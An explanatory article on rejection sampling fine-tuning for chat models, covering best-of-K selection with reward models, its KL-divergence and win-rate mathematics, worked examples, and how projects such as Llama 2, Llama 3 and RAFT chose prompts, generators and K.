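# Rejection sampling fine-tuning for aligning chat models

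## What rejection sampling fine-tuning is

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a method of training chat models, the language models that answer users in conversation. A developer has the model generate several answers to each of many prompts, scores them with a second model trained on human judgements, and then trains the chat model further on the highest-scoring answers. Developers do this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to bring the model's answers closer to what people want. Reinforcement learning has the same goal but is more complex, and some developers use both.

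### Policies, supervised fine-tuning and reward models

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one of them. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer y of T tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

π(y | x) = Π π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 … T

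A chat model defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Answers sampled from the same policy for the same prompt can differ considerably in quality, and rejection sampling fine-tuning depends on this variation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given answers. The developer collects prompts with good answers, often from human writers, and adjusts the policy's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss:

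loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 … T

The loss is small when the policy already gives each token of the answer a high probability. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's openly released chat models, sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models that this is done because the model should learn how to respond, not how to ask. In a conversation of several turns, the developer can include only the last answer in the loss or all of the assistant's answers.

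The quality of the answers used for training limits how good SFT can be. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the loss pushes the policy towards every human demonstration, including weak ones, and does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from harmless differences, such as choosing another synonym. Good demonstrations are also expensive. Touvron and colleagues at Meta manually reviewed 180 examples and found that samples from their SFT model were often competitive with answers written by human annotators. They concluded that they could shift annotators' effort from writing answers to comparing them.

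Comparisons need a different kind of training. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, and the developer uses many such preference pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is usually itself a language model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a number. The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and the probability that one answer beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r turns this into

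P(a beats b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers −log sigmoid(r_better − r_worse) over the annotators' pairs, which pulls the score of the better answer above that of the worse.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 1.9 means nothing by itself. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, this training also doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare.

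In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the probabilities are accurate. They checked how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher-scoring answer at each score difference. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very well, and those also trained on harm comparisons were slightly under-confident. This agreement covers answers like those in the training data, but the researchers found serious failures when they pushed scores much higher.

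### The procedure in four steps

With a policy that can already hold a conversation, the method runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts and a reward model.
2. Draw K answers to each prompt from the policy. These are the candidates.
3. Score every candidate with the reward model and rank the candidates for each prompt. The highest-ranked is normally the winner.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the winners, with the same loss as in SFT.

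Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, sets out the same four stages.

This invented example follows one prompt through the steps. In step 1, the developer's set includes the prompt "How do I keep basil alive on a windowsill?" In step 2, the policy produces four candidates (K = 4), and in step 3, the reward model scores them. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores.

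| Candidate | Answer | Score | Predicted chance that B beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Water it often. | 0.4 | 82% |
| B | Use your sunniest window, water when the soil feels dry, and pinch off the flowers. | 1.9 | – |
| C | Basil is a herb in the mint family. | −0.3 | 90% |
| D | Keep it in a dark cupboard and water it monthly. | −1.2 | 96% |

B wins, so in step 4 the developer adds the prompt and B to a training set with the winners for all the other prompts, and runs SFT on the whole set. Suppose "sunniest" is a single token and the policy gave it a probability of 0.2 at its place in B. It then contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.3, the contribution falls to about 1.20. Every token of B contributes to the loss in this way, so training tends to raise all their probabilities. Because all answers depend on the same weights, the policy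 may also become more likely to give practical advice when someone asks about mint.

The loss has no terms for the other three candidates, so training doesn't directly push the policy away from the dark cupboard, and any fall in the probability of D is a side effect of training on B. The winning margin isn't used either. Scores of 4, 19, −3 and −12 would have produced the same training set. In *RAFT* ("reward ranked fine-tuning"), Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) count this as an advantage, since a method that uses only the ranking is less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

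### Rounds, and the line between offline and online

A round is one full cycle of drawing, scoring, selecting and fine-tuning. The developer draws all of a round's training answers before updating any weights, so the round is offline. An online method draws new answers from the current policy between updates. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Touvron and colleagues call the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in this field, is online because each step trains on answers from the policy that the previous step produced.

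The difference matters because the policy changes as it trains. By the last update of a round, its answers may be quite unlike the candidates it gave at the start, and the reward model has scored none of these new answers. Another round fixes this because the developer draws new candidates from the updated policy, scores them, and trains on winners that the old policy might rarely have produced.

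A method that repeats its rounds therefore lies between offline and online. Its data are at most one round out of date, so shorter rounds bring it closer to online. If each round were a single batch of prompts and a single update, every update would use answers from the current policy, and the method would be online. Actual rounds are much longer. In the main experiments of Dong and colleagues, each round took 2,048 prompts and trained on the winners for two passes. Training levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds with K at 16 or 32, and after 15 to 18 with K at 8, so the policy supplied new data a dozen or so times in a run. Touvron and colleagues likewise say that repeating rounds made the differences between their method and PPO "less pronounced". They add that their method explores K answers to a prompt, while PPO generates one.

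The literature does not use these two words consistently. Stiennon and colleagues call their work offline because they sent comparisons to human labellers in large batches and retrained between them, although they trained the policy with PPO. Bai and colleagues use "online" to mean that they updated both the reward model and the policy with new human feedback about once a week. Dong and colleagues call their samples "online generated" but their training "off-policy", meaning that the policy being trained can differ from the one that generated the answers. Much of the confusion clears up if one distinguishes between refreshing the model's answers and refreshing the human judgements.

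### What else goes by the name

Lambert traces the name of rejection sampling fine-tuning to rejection sampling, an older statistical method for sampling from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. The method draws samples from an easier distribution and accepts each one with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two densities at that point, so the accepted samples follow the target distribution exactly. In Lambert's analogy, high-quality answers are the target, the current policy is the easier distribution, and the reward model is the filter.

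Choosing the best of K only loosely resembles exact rejection sampling. Exact rejection sampling accepts or rejects each draw independently, while here the choice of a candidate depends on the other candidates' scores. B won with 1.9, but it would have lost to a fifth candidate with 2.5. The developer also doesn't specify a target distribution beforehand. Instead, the choice of K, the policy and the reward model determine the distribution of the winners.

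Some developers also use the term "rejection sampling" for keeping every answer that meets a set standard, such as a minimum score or, in mathematics and programming, a correct final result or code that passes its tests. Lambert lists filtering by quality or correctness as an optional step in assembling ordinary SFT data. The number of answers kept then varies. With a minimum score of 0, both A and B would enter the training set; with a minimum of 2, none of the four would, and the question about basil would be dropped from training. Keeping the best of K always selects an answer, even when all K are poor. A minimum score also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which training the reward model on comparisons within a prompt does not ensure. A correctness check avoids this problem, but it needs questions with checkable answers, and much of what people ask a chat model has none.

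All of these differ from best-of-K sampling, in which a system draws K answers at the time of use and shows the user the one with the highest score, without changing the model. The selection is identical to step 3 above, but best-of-K sampling needs K answers and K scores for every question a user asks. Rejection sampling fine-tuning needs them only during training, and afterwards the model produces a single answer to each question. However, the developer can't be certain of the result, because the fine-tuned policy only approximates the selection it learned from. Dong and colleagues describe their method as one in which the policy learns in each round from the best-of-K version of itself, which improves along with it.

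### From reranking to fine-tuning

Researchers used reward models to select samples before they began fine-tuning on the selected samples. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were training models to summarise Reddit posts with PPO, and also tried what they called a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They drew between 8 and 512 summaries from a supervised model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which didn't require training the policy. They included the selected summaries in further human comparisons, which helped train later reward models. One of their figures is labelled "best-of-N rejection sampling".

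A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the technique in its main system, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based web browser. The system drew 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on model size, and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the largest model's best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the reward model gave a smaller gain, at 58%. The best-of-64 system used far more computation on each question, which Nakano and colleagues name among the possible reasons for its lead.

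Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used the technique to help gather data. Crowdworkers talked to a system that usually drew 16 answers from a 52-billion-parameter model and selected among them with a reward model of the same size. The researchers collected about 52,000 comparisons of helpfulness this way, and 2,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. The system was slow enough that the crowdworkers brought it up, and the researchers increased their pay.

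The researchers in these three projects did not report fine-tuning the policy on the selected outputs. That step appears in two 2023 papers. Dong and colleagues proposed it as a middle way between SFT on a fixed dataset, which they considered stable but weaker, and PPO, which they considered unstable and memory-intensive. Touvron and colleagues used it on Llama 2-Chat, at first alone and later together with PPO. They say they go "one step further" than selection by using the selected outputs for a gradient update. They credit a 2019 paper by Deng and colleagues with the same reranking idea, and liken their fine-tuning on ranked samples to 2020 work by Scialom and colleagues.

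Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods in preference fine-tuning". He writes that it has no canonical implementation and that nobody has explained why it works so well. His examples of prominent users include WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant, which selected answers without training on them, so the list of projects that fine-tuned on the selected answers is shorter. His claim that the method is poorly documented is easier to accept. Dong and colleagues published their settings, but only for a model of 7 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues report that reusing selected answers from earlier rounds brought considerable improvements, but give no figures. In his lecture, Lambert adds that he knows of no fully open reproduction and suspects that the difficulty is in training the reward model.

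## What keeping the best of K does to a model's answers

The developer fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers, which follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary answers. This best-of-K distribution depends only on the policy, the ranking and K, so the developer can work out what the selection does before training anything.

### The best-of-K distribution

Take a single prompt and suppose that no two answers have the same score. Let F(r) be the share of the policy's answers that score below r, so that an answer with F = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the policy produces. For an answer to win, one of the K draws must produce it and the other K − 1 must all score lower. Any of the K draws could be the one that produces it, and the rest all fall below it with probability F(r)^(K−1). The density of the winner is therefore

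π_K(y | x) = K · F(r)^(K−1) · π(y | x)

where r is the score of y. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give this formula for scores that vary continuously. They consider that a mild assumption for language models, which have a vast number of possible answers, most of them individually very improbable.

Selection multiplies an answer's probability by K · F(r)^(K−1). With K = 4, a median answer becomes half as likely, answers above the 63rd percentile become more likely, and an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely. With K = 16, only answers above the 83rd percentile become more likely, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

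Keeping the best of K multiplies the probability of even the best answer by at most K. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this cap in its proofs. For example, an answer that the policy gives once in a million draws will win best-of-16 at most 16 times in a million. Selection therefore makes a good answer common only if the policy already gives it fairly often.

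If K candidates and one extra answer are sampled from the same policy, each is equally likely to have the highest reward model score. The extra answer therefore scores highest with probability 1/(K + 1), and the best of the K candidates beats it with probability K/(K + 1), which is 80% for K = 4, 94% for K = 16 and 98.5% for K = 64. People disagree with the reward model and with one another, which may be why they preferred WebGPT's best of 64 only 68% of the time.

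### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt: a poor one with probability 0.5 and score 1, a fair one with probability 0.3 and score 2, and a good one with probability 0.2 and score 3. The continuous formula no longer applies because several candidates can be identical. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact version. The probability that an answer is selected is the probability that all K candidates score no higher than it, minus the probability that all K score lower.

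With K = 4, rejection sampling keeps the poor answer only if all four candidates are poor, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. All four are poor or fair with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, so it keeps the fair answer with probability 0.4096 − 0.0625 = 0.347. It keeps the good answer with the remaining probability, 0.590.

| Answer | Score | Policy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.00002 |
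| Fair | 2 | 0.3 | 0.347 | 0.028 |
| Good | 3 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.972 |
| Mean score | | 1.70 | 2.53 | 2.97 |

Best-of-4 makes the good answer 2.95 times as likely, where the maximum possible increase is 4 times. The fair answer becomes slightly more likely, because it wins whenever no candidate is good and at least one is fair. If a tie counts as half a win, the winner beats a fresh answer 77% of the time. Beirami and colleagues prove that this rate can't exceed K/(K + 1), which is 80% for K = 4, and the rate here is lower because of ties.

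### How far selection moves the policy

Researchers usually measure the distance between a new distribution p and the original policy π with the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / π(y | x)], summed over all answers y

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept its earlier abilities, but it is an imperfect indicator. Gui and colleagues found large changes in the length of models' answers that their estimates of the divergence did not reflect.

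For best-of-K, the logarithm in this sum is log K + (K − 1) · log F(r). The percentile of an ordinary answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the winner's percentile is the largest of K such random numbers. The logarithm of that largest number averages −1/K, which gives

KL(π_K ‖ π) = log K − (K − 1)/K

The result is 0.64 nats for K = 4, 1.84 for K = 16 and 3.17 for K = 64. It doesn't depend on the scores or the prompt, so a developer who chooses K knows it in advance.

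Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound for a language model with finitely many answers, though Stiennon and colleagues, among others, had treated it as exact. Their example is a model that gives two answers with equal probability. As K grows, the better answer's probability rises from 0.5 towards 1 and the divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising without limit. In the three-answer example, the true divergence is 0.56 nats for best-of-4 and 1.47 for best-of-16, while the formula gives 0.64 and 1.84. The true divergence there can never exceed log 5, or 1.61, because the good answer's probability can rise at most fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

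Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, states that the formula is an equality only if there are infinitely many possible answers, each with its own score, and F is continuous and strictly increasing. No language model meets these conditions exactly, but many prompts come close. According to Beirami and colleagues, if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2K(K − 1)δ. For K = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is inaccurate on prompts with one dominant answer. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose even with K around 20. In such cases it overstates how far selection moves the policy, so it still serves as an upper bound.

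This limit applies to the selection itself. A policy fine-tuned on winners can drift further, for instance by learning patterns specific to the particular winners in its training set.

### Why large values of K pay less and less

Keeping the best of K answers raises the score more when the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt vary more. If those scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best answer's expected score exceeds the mean by σ times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws.

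| K | KL formula (nats) | Expected gain (in σ) | Mroueh's ceiling (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 2.04 | 2.21 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

The first four candidates raise the kept answer's score by about one standard deviation. The next twelve add 0.74, and another fourteen add only 0.28. Each candidate takes about the same compute to draw and score, so each further increase of the same size takes more compute than the last.

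The ceiling in the last column is σ · √(2 · KL). Mroueh proves it for any score distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The ceiling also applies to reinforcement learning, so no algorithm can gain more score at the same divergence from the same policy. Only a policy with heavier tails, one that produces exceptionally high-scoring answers more often, could exceed it. With normal scores, best-of-K comes within about 10% of the ceiling at each K in the table.

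Dong and colleagues derive a similar limit without assuming a particular shape for the score distribution. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the best of K exceeds the policy's mean by at most B · √(log K / 2). Doubling this limit requires raising K to its fourth power, for example from 4 to 256. They give this as their reason for repeating rounds with a moderate K. In their experiment, the starting policy's best of 8 had an average score of 2.48, and its best of 32 averaged 3.43. Quadrupling the number of candidates still raised the average by 0.95 points, a substantial gain compared with the policy's average of 0.77.

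### Two rounds of best-of-4 and one of best-of-16

Suppose one round of fine-tuning made the policy match the best-of-K distribution exactly. The best of K answers scores no higher than r only if all K do, so the share of answers scoring no higher than r falls from F to F^K. A second round raises this share to the power of K again, giving F^(K²), the same as one round of best-of-K².

In the three-answer example, the cumulative shares after one round of best-of-4 are 0.0625, 0.4096 and 1. A second round raises these to the fourth power, giving 0.00002, 0.028 and 1, so the good answer wins with probability 0.972, the same as in the best-of-16 column above. The two rounds draw eight answers per prompt in total, compared with 16 for the single round. By the same arithmetic, twelve perfect rounds with K = 8 would equal one round of best-of-69-billion but draw only 96 answers per prompt.

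Actual training falls far short of this. With K = 8, the policy that Dong and colleagues trained had an average score of 2.14 after 15 to 18 rounds, below the starting policy's 2.48 with best-of-8. With K = 32, the trained policy scored 2.29, compared with 3.43 for the starting policy with best-of-32. The comparison is rough because they tested every model with the same sampling settings, but two perfect rounds at K = 8 would have matched the starting policy's best-of-64.

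Gui and colleagues show that, given unlimited data, minimising the SFT loss on winners would make the policy equal the best-of-K distribution. But developers normally train on only one winner per prompt, which gives very little information about the distribution for that prompt. The model has to learn what winners have in common from thousands of unrelated prompts, and a few passes over the data may teach it only part of this. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the best of 8 answers in a dialogue task and a summarisation task. The fine-tuned model was only slightly better than the starting model. When they added a loss term that contrasts the best candidate with the worst, the model came much closer to the best-of-K distribution, and they concluded that SFT on winners uses its data inefficiently. They ran only one round, which may be why their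 gain was so much smaller than that of Dong and colleagues.

SFT on winners minimises KL(π_K ‖ policy), where π_K is the best-of-K distribution. This loss penalises the policy heavily for giving a likely winner too little probability, but only lightly for leaving some probability on poor answers. *BOND* (2024), a method for training a policy towards π_K, combines this divergence with the reverse one, KL(policy ‖ π_K). In experiments with K = 4 and K = 16, an equal mix brought the policy close to π_K by both measures, which neither divergence achieved alone.

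### The KL-regularised target

Reinforcement learning for chat models usually aims at a different distribution. The developer looks for the policy p that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(p ‖ π)

where E[r] is the average score under p and π is the reference model, the starting model from which the method measures distance. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(r / β) / Z

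where Z is the sum of π(y | x) · exp(r / β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the KL-regularised target. A high β keeps it close to the reference model, and a low β concentrates it on the highest scores. Any other policy p falls short of the maximum by exactly β · KL(p ‖ π*), as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, so getting closer to the target in this sense and getting a better value of the objective are the same thing.

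For the three-answer example with β = 1, multiplying each probability by e to the power of its score gives 1.36, 2.22 and 4.02. Dividing by their sum, 7.59, gives the target probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The best-of-4 probabilities of 0.0625, 0.347 and 0.590 are not far from these, although best-of-4 makes the poor answer much less likely. Best-of-4 has a higher mean score than the target, 2.53 against 2.35, but it also moves further from the reference model, so its value on the objective is lower, at 1.97 against 2.03.

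### Reaching the target by exact rejection sampling

Exact rejection sampling can draw from this target without any training. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, state the rule as a lemma in their work on GRAFT, a general account of fine-tuning on selected samples, which they apply mainly to image generators. Draw an answer from the reference model and accept it with probability

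exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r_max is a number that no score exceeds. The chance of drawing an answer and then accepting it is π(y | x) · exp(r / β) times a constant that is the same for all answers. Among accepted answers the constant cancels, leaving the target distribution.

In the example, r_max is 3, so the rule accepts the good answer every time, the fair one with probability e⁻¹ = 0.368 and the poor one with probability e⁻² = 0.135. It accepts 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.378 of all draws, or one in 2.6. Of the accepted answers, 0.2 / 0.378 = 52.9% are good, which matches the target.

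The rule is difficult to use when β is small. As β approaches zero, it accepts only the highest-scoring answers, so the acceptance rate falls to the probability of drawing one. That probability is 0.2 in the example, which is manageable, but a real policy may have only a tiny chance of producing its highest-scoring answer. Suppose that scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that r_max is five standard deviations above the mean. The rule then accepts about one draw in 90 when β = 1, and about one in 3,000 when β = 0.5.

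The average number of draws per accepted answer equals the largest factor by which the target raises any answer's probability, provided that r_max is the highest score the policy can reach. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this factor can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If the target doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token answer, the factor for that answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Setting r_max too high increases the number of draws further, because it lowers every acceptance probability. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, call strong alignment by exact rejection sampling computationally infeasible for these reasons. They propose a sampler that learns looser acceptance rules and allows a small error in the resulting distribution.

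Best-of-K avoids the problem because it always takes K draws, but it gives up the guarantee of reaching a chosen target. Anil and colleagues count RSO, which uses statistical rejection sampling to build preference pairs, among the methods that fine-tune on samples selected in ways like these.

### Ranks instead of scores

A second lemma from the GRAFT paper connects the two approaches by showing that, for a broad class of selection rules, the accepted answers follow the KL-regularised target for some reshaped score. For best-of-K, the reshaped score divided by β is (K − 1) · log F(r). (The paper prints K · log F(r), but its general formula gives the factor K − 1, which agrees with the density above.) Best-of-K therefore also trades off score against divergence, using a score that depends only on an answer's percentile.

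Best-of-K is very good at removing bad answers but makes little distinction between good and outstanding ones, because the logarithm of an answer's percentile is steep at the bottom and almost flat at the top. With K = 4, moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th makes an answer's weight 1,000 times larger, while moving from the 90th to the 99th raises it by only a third.

Unlike best-of-K, the KL-regularised target takes into account how much higher one answer scores than another. If the good answer in the example scored 10 instead of 3, best-of-4 would still choose it with probability 0.590, while the target with β = 1 would give it 0.999. If the score of 10 is accurate, best-of-K loses useful information by ignoring the size of the lead. But if it is a reward model error, best-of-K limits the damage, because it can make an answer at most K times as likely in one round.

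Redrawing until an answer meets a minimum score produces yet another distribution. If a share w of the policy's answers would pass, Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence from the policy is log(1/w) and that the accepted answer beats a fresh one with probability 1 − w/2. Accepting only the top quarter takes four draws on average, gives a divergence of 1.39 nats and wins 87.5% of the time. Best-of-4 uses the same number of draws but wins only 80% of the time, so a threshold wins more often for a given average number of draws. Best-of-K wins more often for a given divergence, since best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats and wins 91% of the time.

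Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given divergence. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its percentile. Best-of-K's win rate is within one percentage point of the optimum, and the gap is largest at K = 2. At the divergence of best-of-4, their formulas give 80.4% for the optimum and 80% for best-of-4. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is, so this result alone doesn't make best-of-K optimal for the mean score. In the three-answer example, though, the difference in mean score is also small. The KL-regularised target with β of about 0.72 has the same divergence as best-of-4, 0.56 nats, and its mean score is 2.55, compared with 2.53 for best-of-4.

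## Choosing prompts and drawing the candidates

The best-of-K formulas take the prompts, the generating model and K as given, but a developer has to choose all three, along with the sampling temperature and any instructions that shape the answers. The selected answers can only come from the candidates these choices produce, and drawing the candidates usually takes more computation than training on the selected ones.

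### Where the prompts come from

The simplest option is to reuse the SFT prompts. Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting, though he cites no experiment. The risk is plausible because the policy has already trained on an answer to each prompt, so its candidates may all stay close to that answer, leaving less variation to select from.

Dong and colleagues reused SFT prompts and still made large gains. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on the preferred answers in a public set of 112,000 dialogue comparisons. They then generated candidate responses to prompts from the same set, leaving out prompts longer than 256 tokens. The average score on held-out test prompts rose from 0.77 to as much as 2.33. Each round used 2,048 of the 82,147 remaining prompts, so even 18 rounds needed fewer than half of them. Their main experiments did not include a matching run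 on new prompts, so it is unclear whether reusing prompts reduced the gains.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected new prompts with each batch of human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta drew candidates for prompts taken from annotators' conversations with earlier versions of the model. As the model improved, the developers made the prompts more complex and aimed them at its weak areas. The same conversations supplied comparisons for training the reward model, so its scores are more likely to be reliable on these prompts than on unfamiliar ones. Logs of real use would match users' needs even more closely, but a developer has to filter them for private information.

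Rejection sampling may not help with some kinds of prompt. Llama 3's developers left it out for prompts that require the model to use tools such as a search engine, because they saw no gains on their benchmarks.

### Prompts whose candidates all score alike

A prompt whose candidates all score about the same contributes very little, because the winner is then close to a random answer from the policy. The gradient of the log-probability averages to exactly zero over the policy's own samples, so training on a random answer adds noise but has no consistent effect.

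How to handle these prompts depends on whether their candidates are all good or all poor. The developer may have to read some of the answers to find out, because reward model scores are not reliably comparable across prompts.

Most research on the problem comes from online reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. GRPO, a widely used online algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, so a prompt provides no training signal when its answers are all right or all wrong. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that this often happens because too few answers are drawn. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that eight answers are all wrong is 0.9⁸, or 43%. (The paper's figure is 19%.) They tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, which solved 26.5% of a set of problems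 in one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

Discarding such prompts wastes the computation already spent on them, and the policy never learns to solve the difficult ones. Xiong and colleagues instead keep drawing candidates until they have enough correct answers. They report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total amount of generation.

A developer can also estimate difficulty before drawing any candidates. If the policy fails a problem with probability d, the variance of its right-or-wrong reward is d(1 − d), which is largest at d = 0.5. *DARE* (2026) therefore samples problems of medium difficulty most often, but includes some easy and hard ones so that the policy retains easy skills and still trains on hard problems. *S3AC* (2026) estimates difficulty by combining a trained reward predictor with the record of past attempts, which reduces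 the number of answers that training later discards.

The developer could draw a few candidates for every prompt and compare the highest score with the median. If the two are close and the answers are good, more draws are unnecessary. If all the answers are poor, the developer can draw more or switch to a stronger generator, and drop the prompt if neither helps.

Dropping every difficult prompt is risky. When Llama 3's developers filtered their coding data, they kept only samples that an earlier Llama 3 model had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results initially fell because the filter removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. Results recovered after the developers revised some answers to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

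### Which model generates the candidates

The candidates usually come from the latest version of the policy, as in Llama 2-Chat. The policy can already produce these answers, so training has to change it relatively little to make the selected ones common. However, selection does little to promote good answers that the policy almost never gives.

The best checkpoint is sometimes an earlier one. Llama 3's developers usually drew candidates from the best-performing checkpoint of the previous round, or from the one that performed best at a particular skill. For coding prompts they used a code expert. They branched it off the main pretraining run, trained it on a trillion more tokens, of which more than 85% were code, and then aligned it in much the same way as the main model. A specialist like this may often give answers that the general policy gives only rarely. The best-of-K formulas then describe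 the specialist's answers, and the policy has to change more to imitate them.

A larger model offers a similar advantage. Touvron and colleagues drew candidates only from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and trained the smaller versions on its highest-ranked answers. The largest model in a family has no larger model to learn from. In early experiments with synthetic coding data, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 improved significantly when trained on a larger model's output. Training the 405-billion-parameter version on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Its developers then checked the generated programs with code analysis and tests, and trained only on dialogues that passed. These experiments didn't use a reward model to rank candidates, but they suggest that a model's own answers are useful for training only if the selection adds information.

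### How many candidates to draw

Touvron and colleagues plotted the maximum and median reward among 1 to 100 samples, averaged over their training prompts. The maximum rose with the number of samples while the median stayed flat, and they interpret the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. Before choosing K, the number of samples per prompt, a developer can make the same plot with little compute by drawing 100 candidates for a few hundred prompts and calculating the expected maximum reward for every smaller K.

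For Llama 3, K was typically between 10 and 30. Each additional candidate raises the winner's expected score by less than the one before, so a much larger K would have added relatively little.

Dong and colleagues compared three values of K on LLaMA-7B. The scores below come from runs at temperature 0.85 and the times from runs at temperature 1.0, on eight A40 graphics processors.

| K | Average test score after training | Training time (hours) |
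|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | – |
| 8 | 2.180 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 2.251 | 6.05 |
| 32 | 2.329 | 7.05 |

Raising K from 8 to 32 added 0.15 to the score, about a tenth of the gain from training with K = 8. Training with K = 32 took only 41% more time despite drawing four times as many candidates per round, partly because it levelled off in fewer rounds. In a separate comparison at temperature 1.0, human judges preferred the K = 32 model on 40 of 100 prompts and the K = 8 model on 24, with 36 ties. This difference could be due to chance.

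Dong and colleagues recommend the largest K that the available computation permits, which is good advice only while a higher score means a better answer. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested best-of-K sampling with three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems. The reward model's score kept rising with K, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Developers therefore need a second measure of quality, such as human judgements or a correctness check, to choose K.

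### Giving difficult prompts more candidates

Using the same K for every prompt is simple but can be wasteful. It also skews the training set toward easier problems if the developer keeps every correct answer. With K = 16, a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time contributes about 14 answers on average, and one that it solves 10% of the time contributes fewer than two.

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, set K separately for each problem to make the training gradient less noisy. Their rule is

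K ∝ G / √(p + α / p^(β − 1))

where p is the share of answers that are correct, G is the typical size of the gradient from a correct answer, and α and β are settings. When α is zero and G is equal, a problem solved 9% of the time gets three times as many candidates as one solved 81% of the time. A positive α reverses this when p is close to zero, so that the method doesn't spend its budget on problems that are out of reach or have a wrong reference answer.

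The rule needs estimates of p and G, which Yao and colleagues obtained from trial answers. They used the rule with an updated version of Dong and colleagues' method. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters then took between a quarter and half as many updates, though this count leaves out the computation used for the trial answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.4% to 39.6%. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the final accuracy was almost the same, at 49.13% compared with 49.06%.

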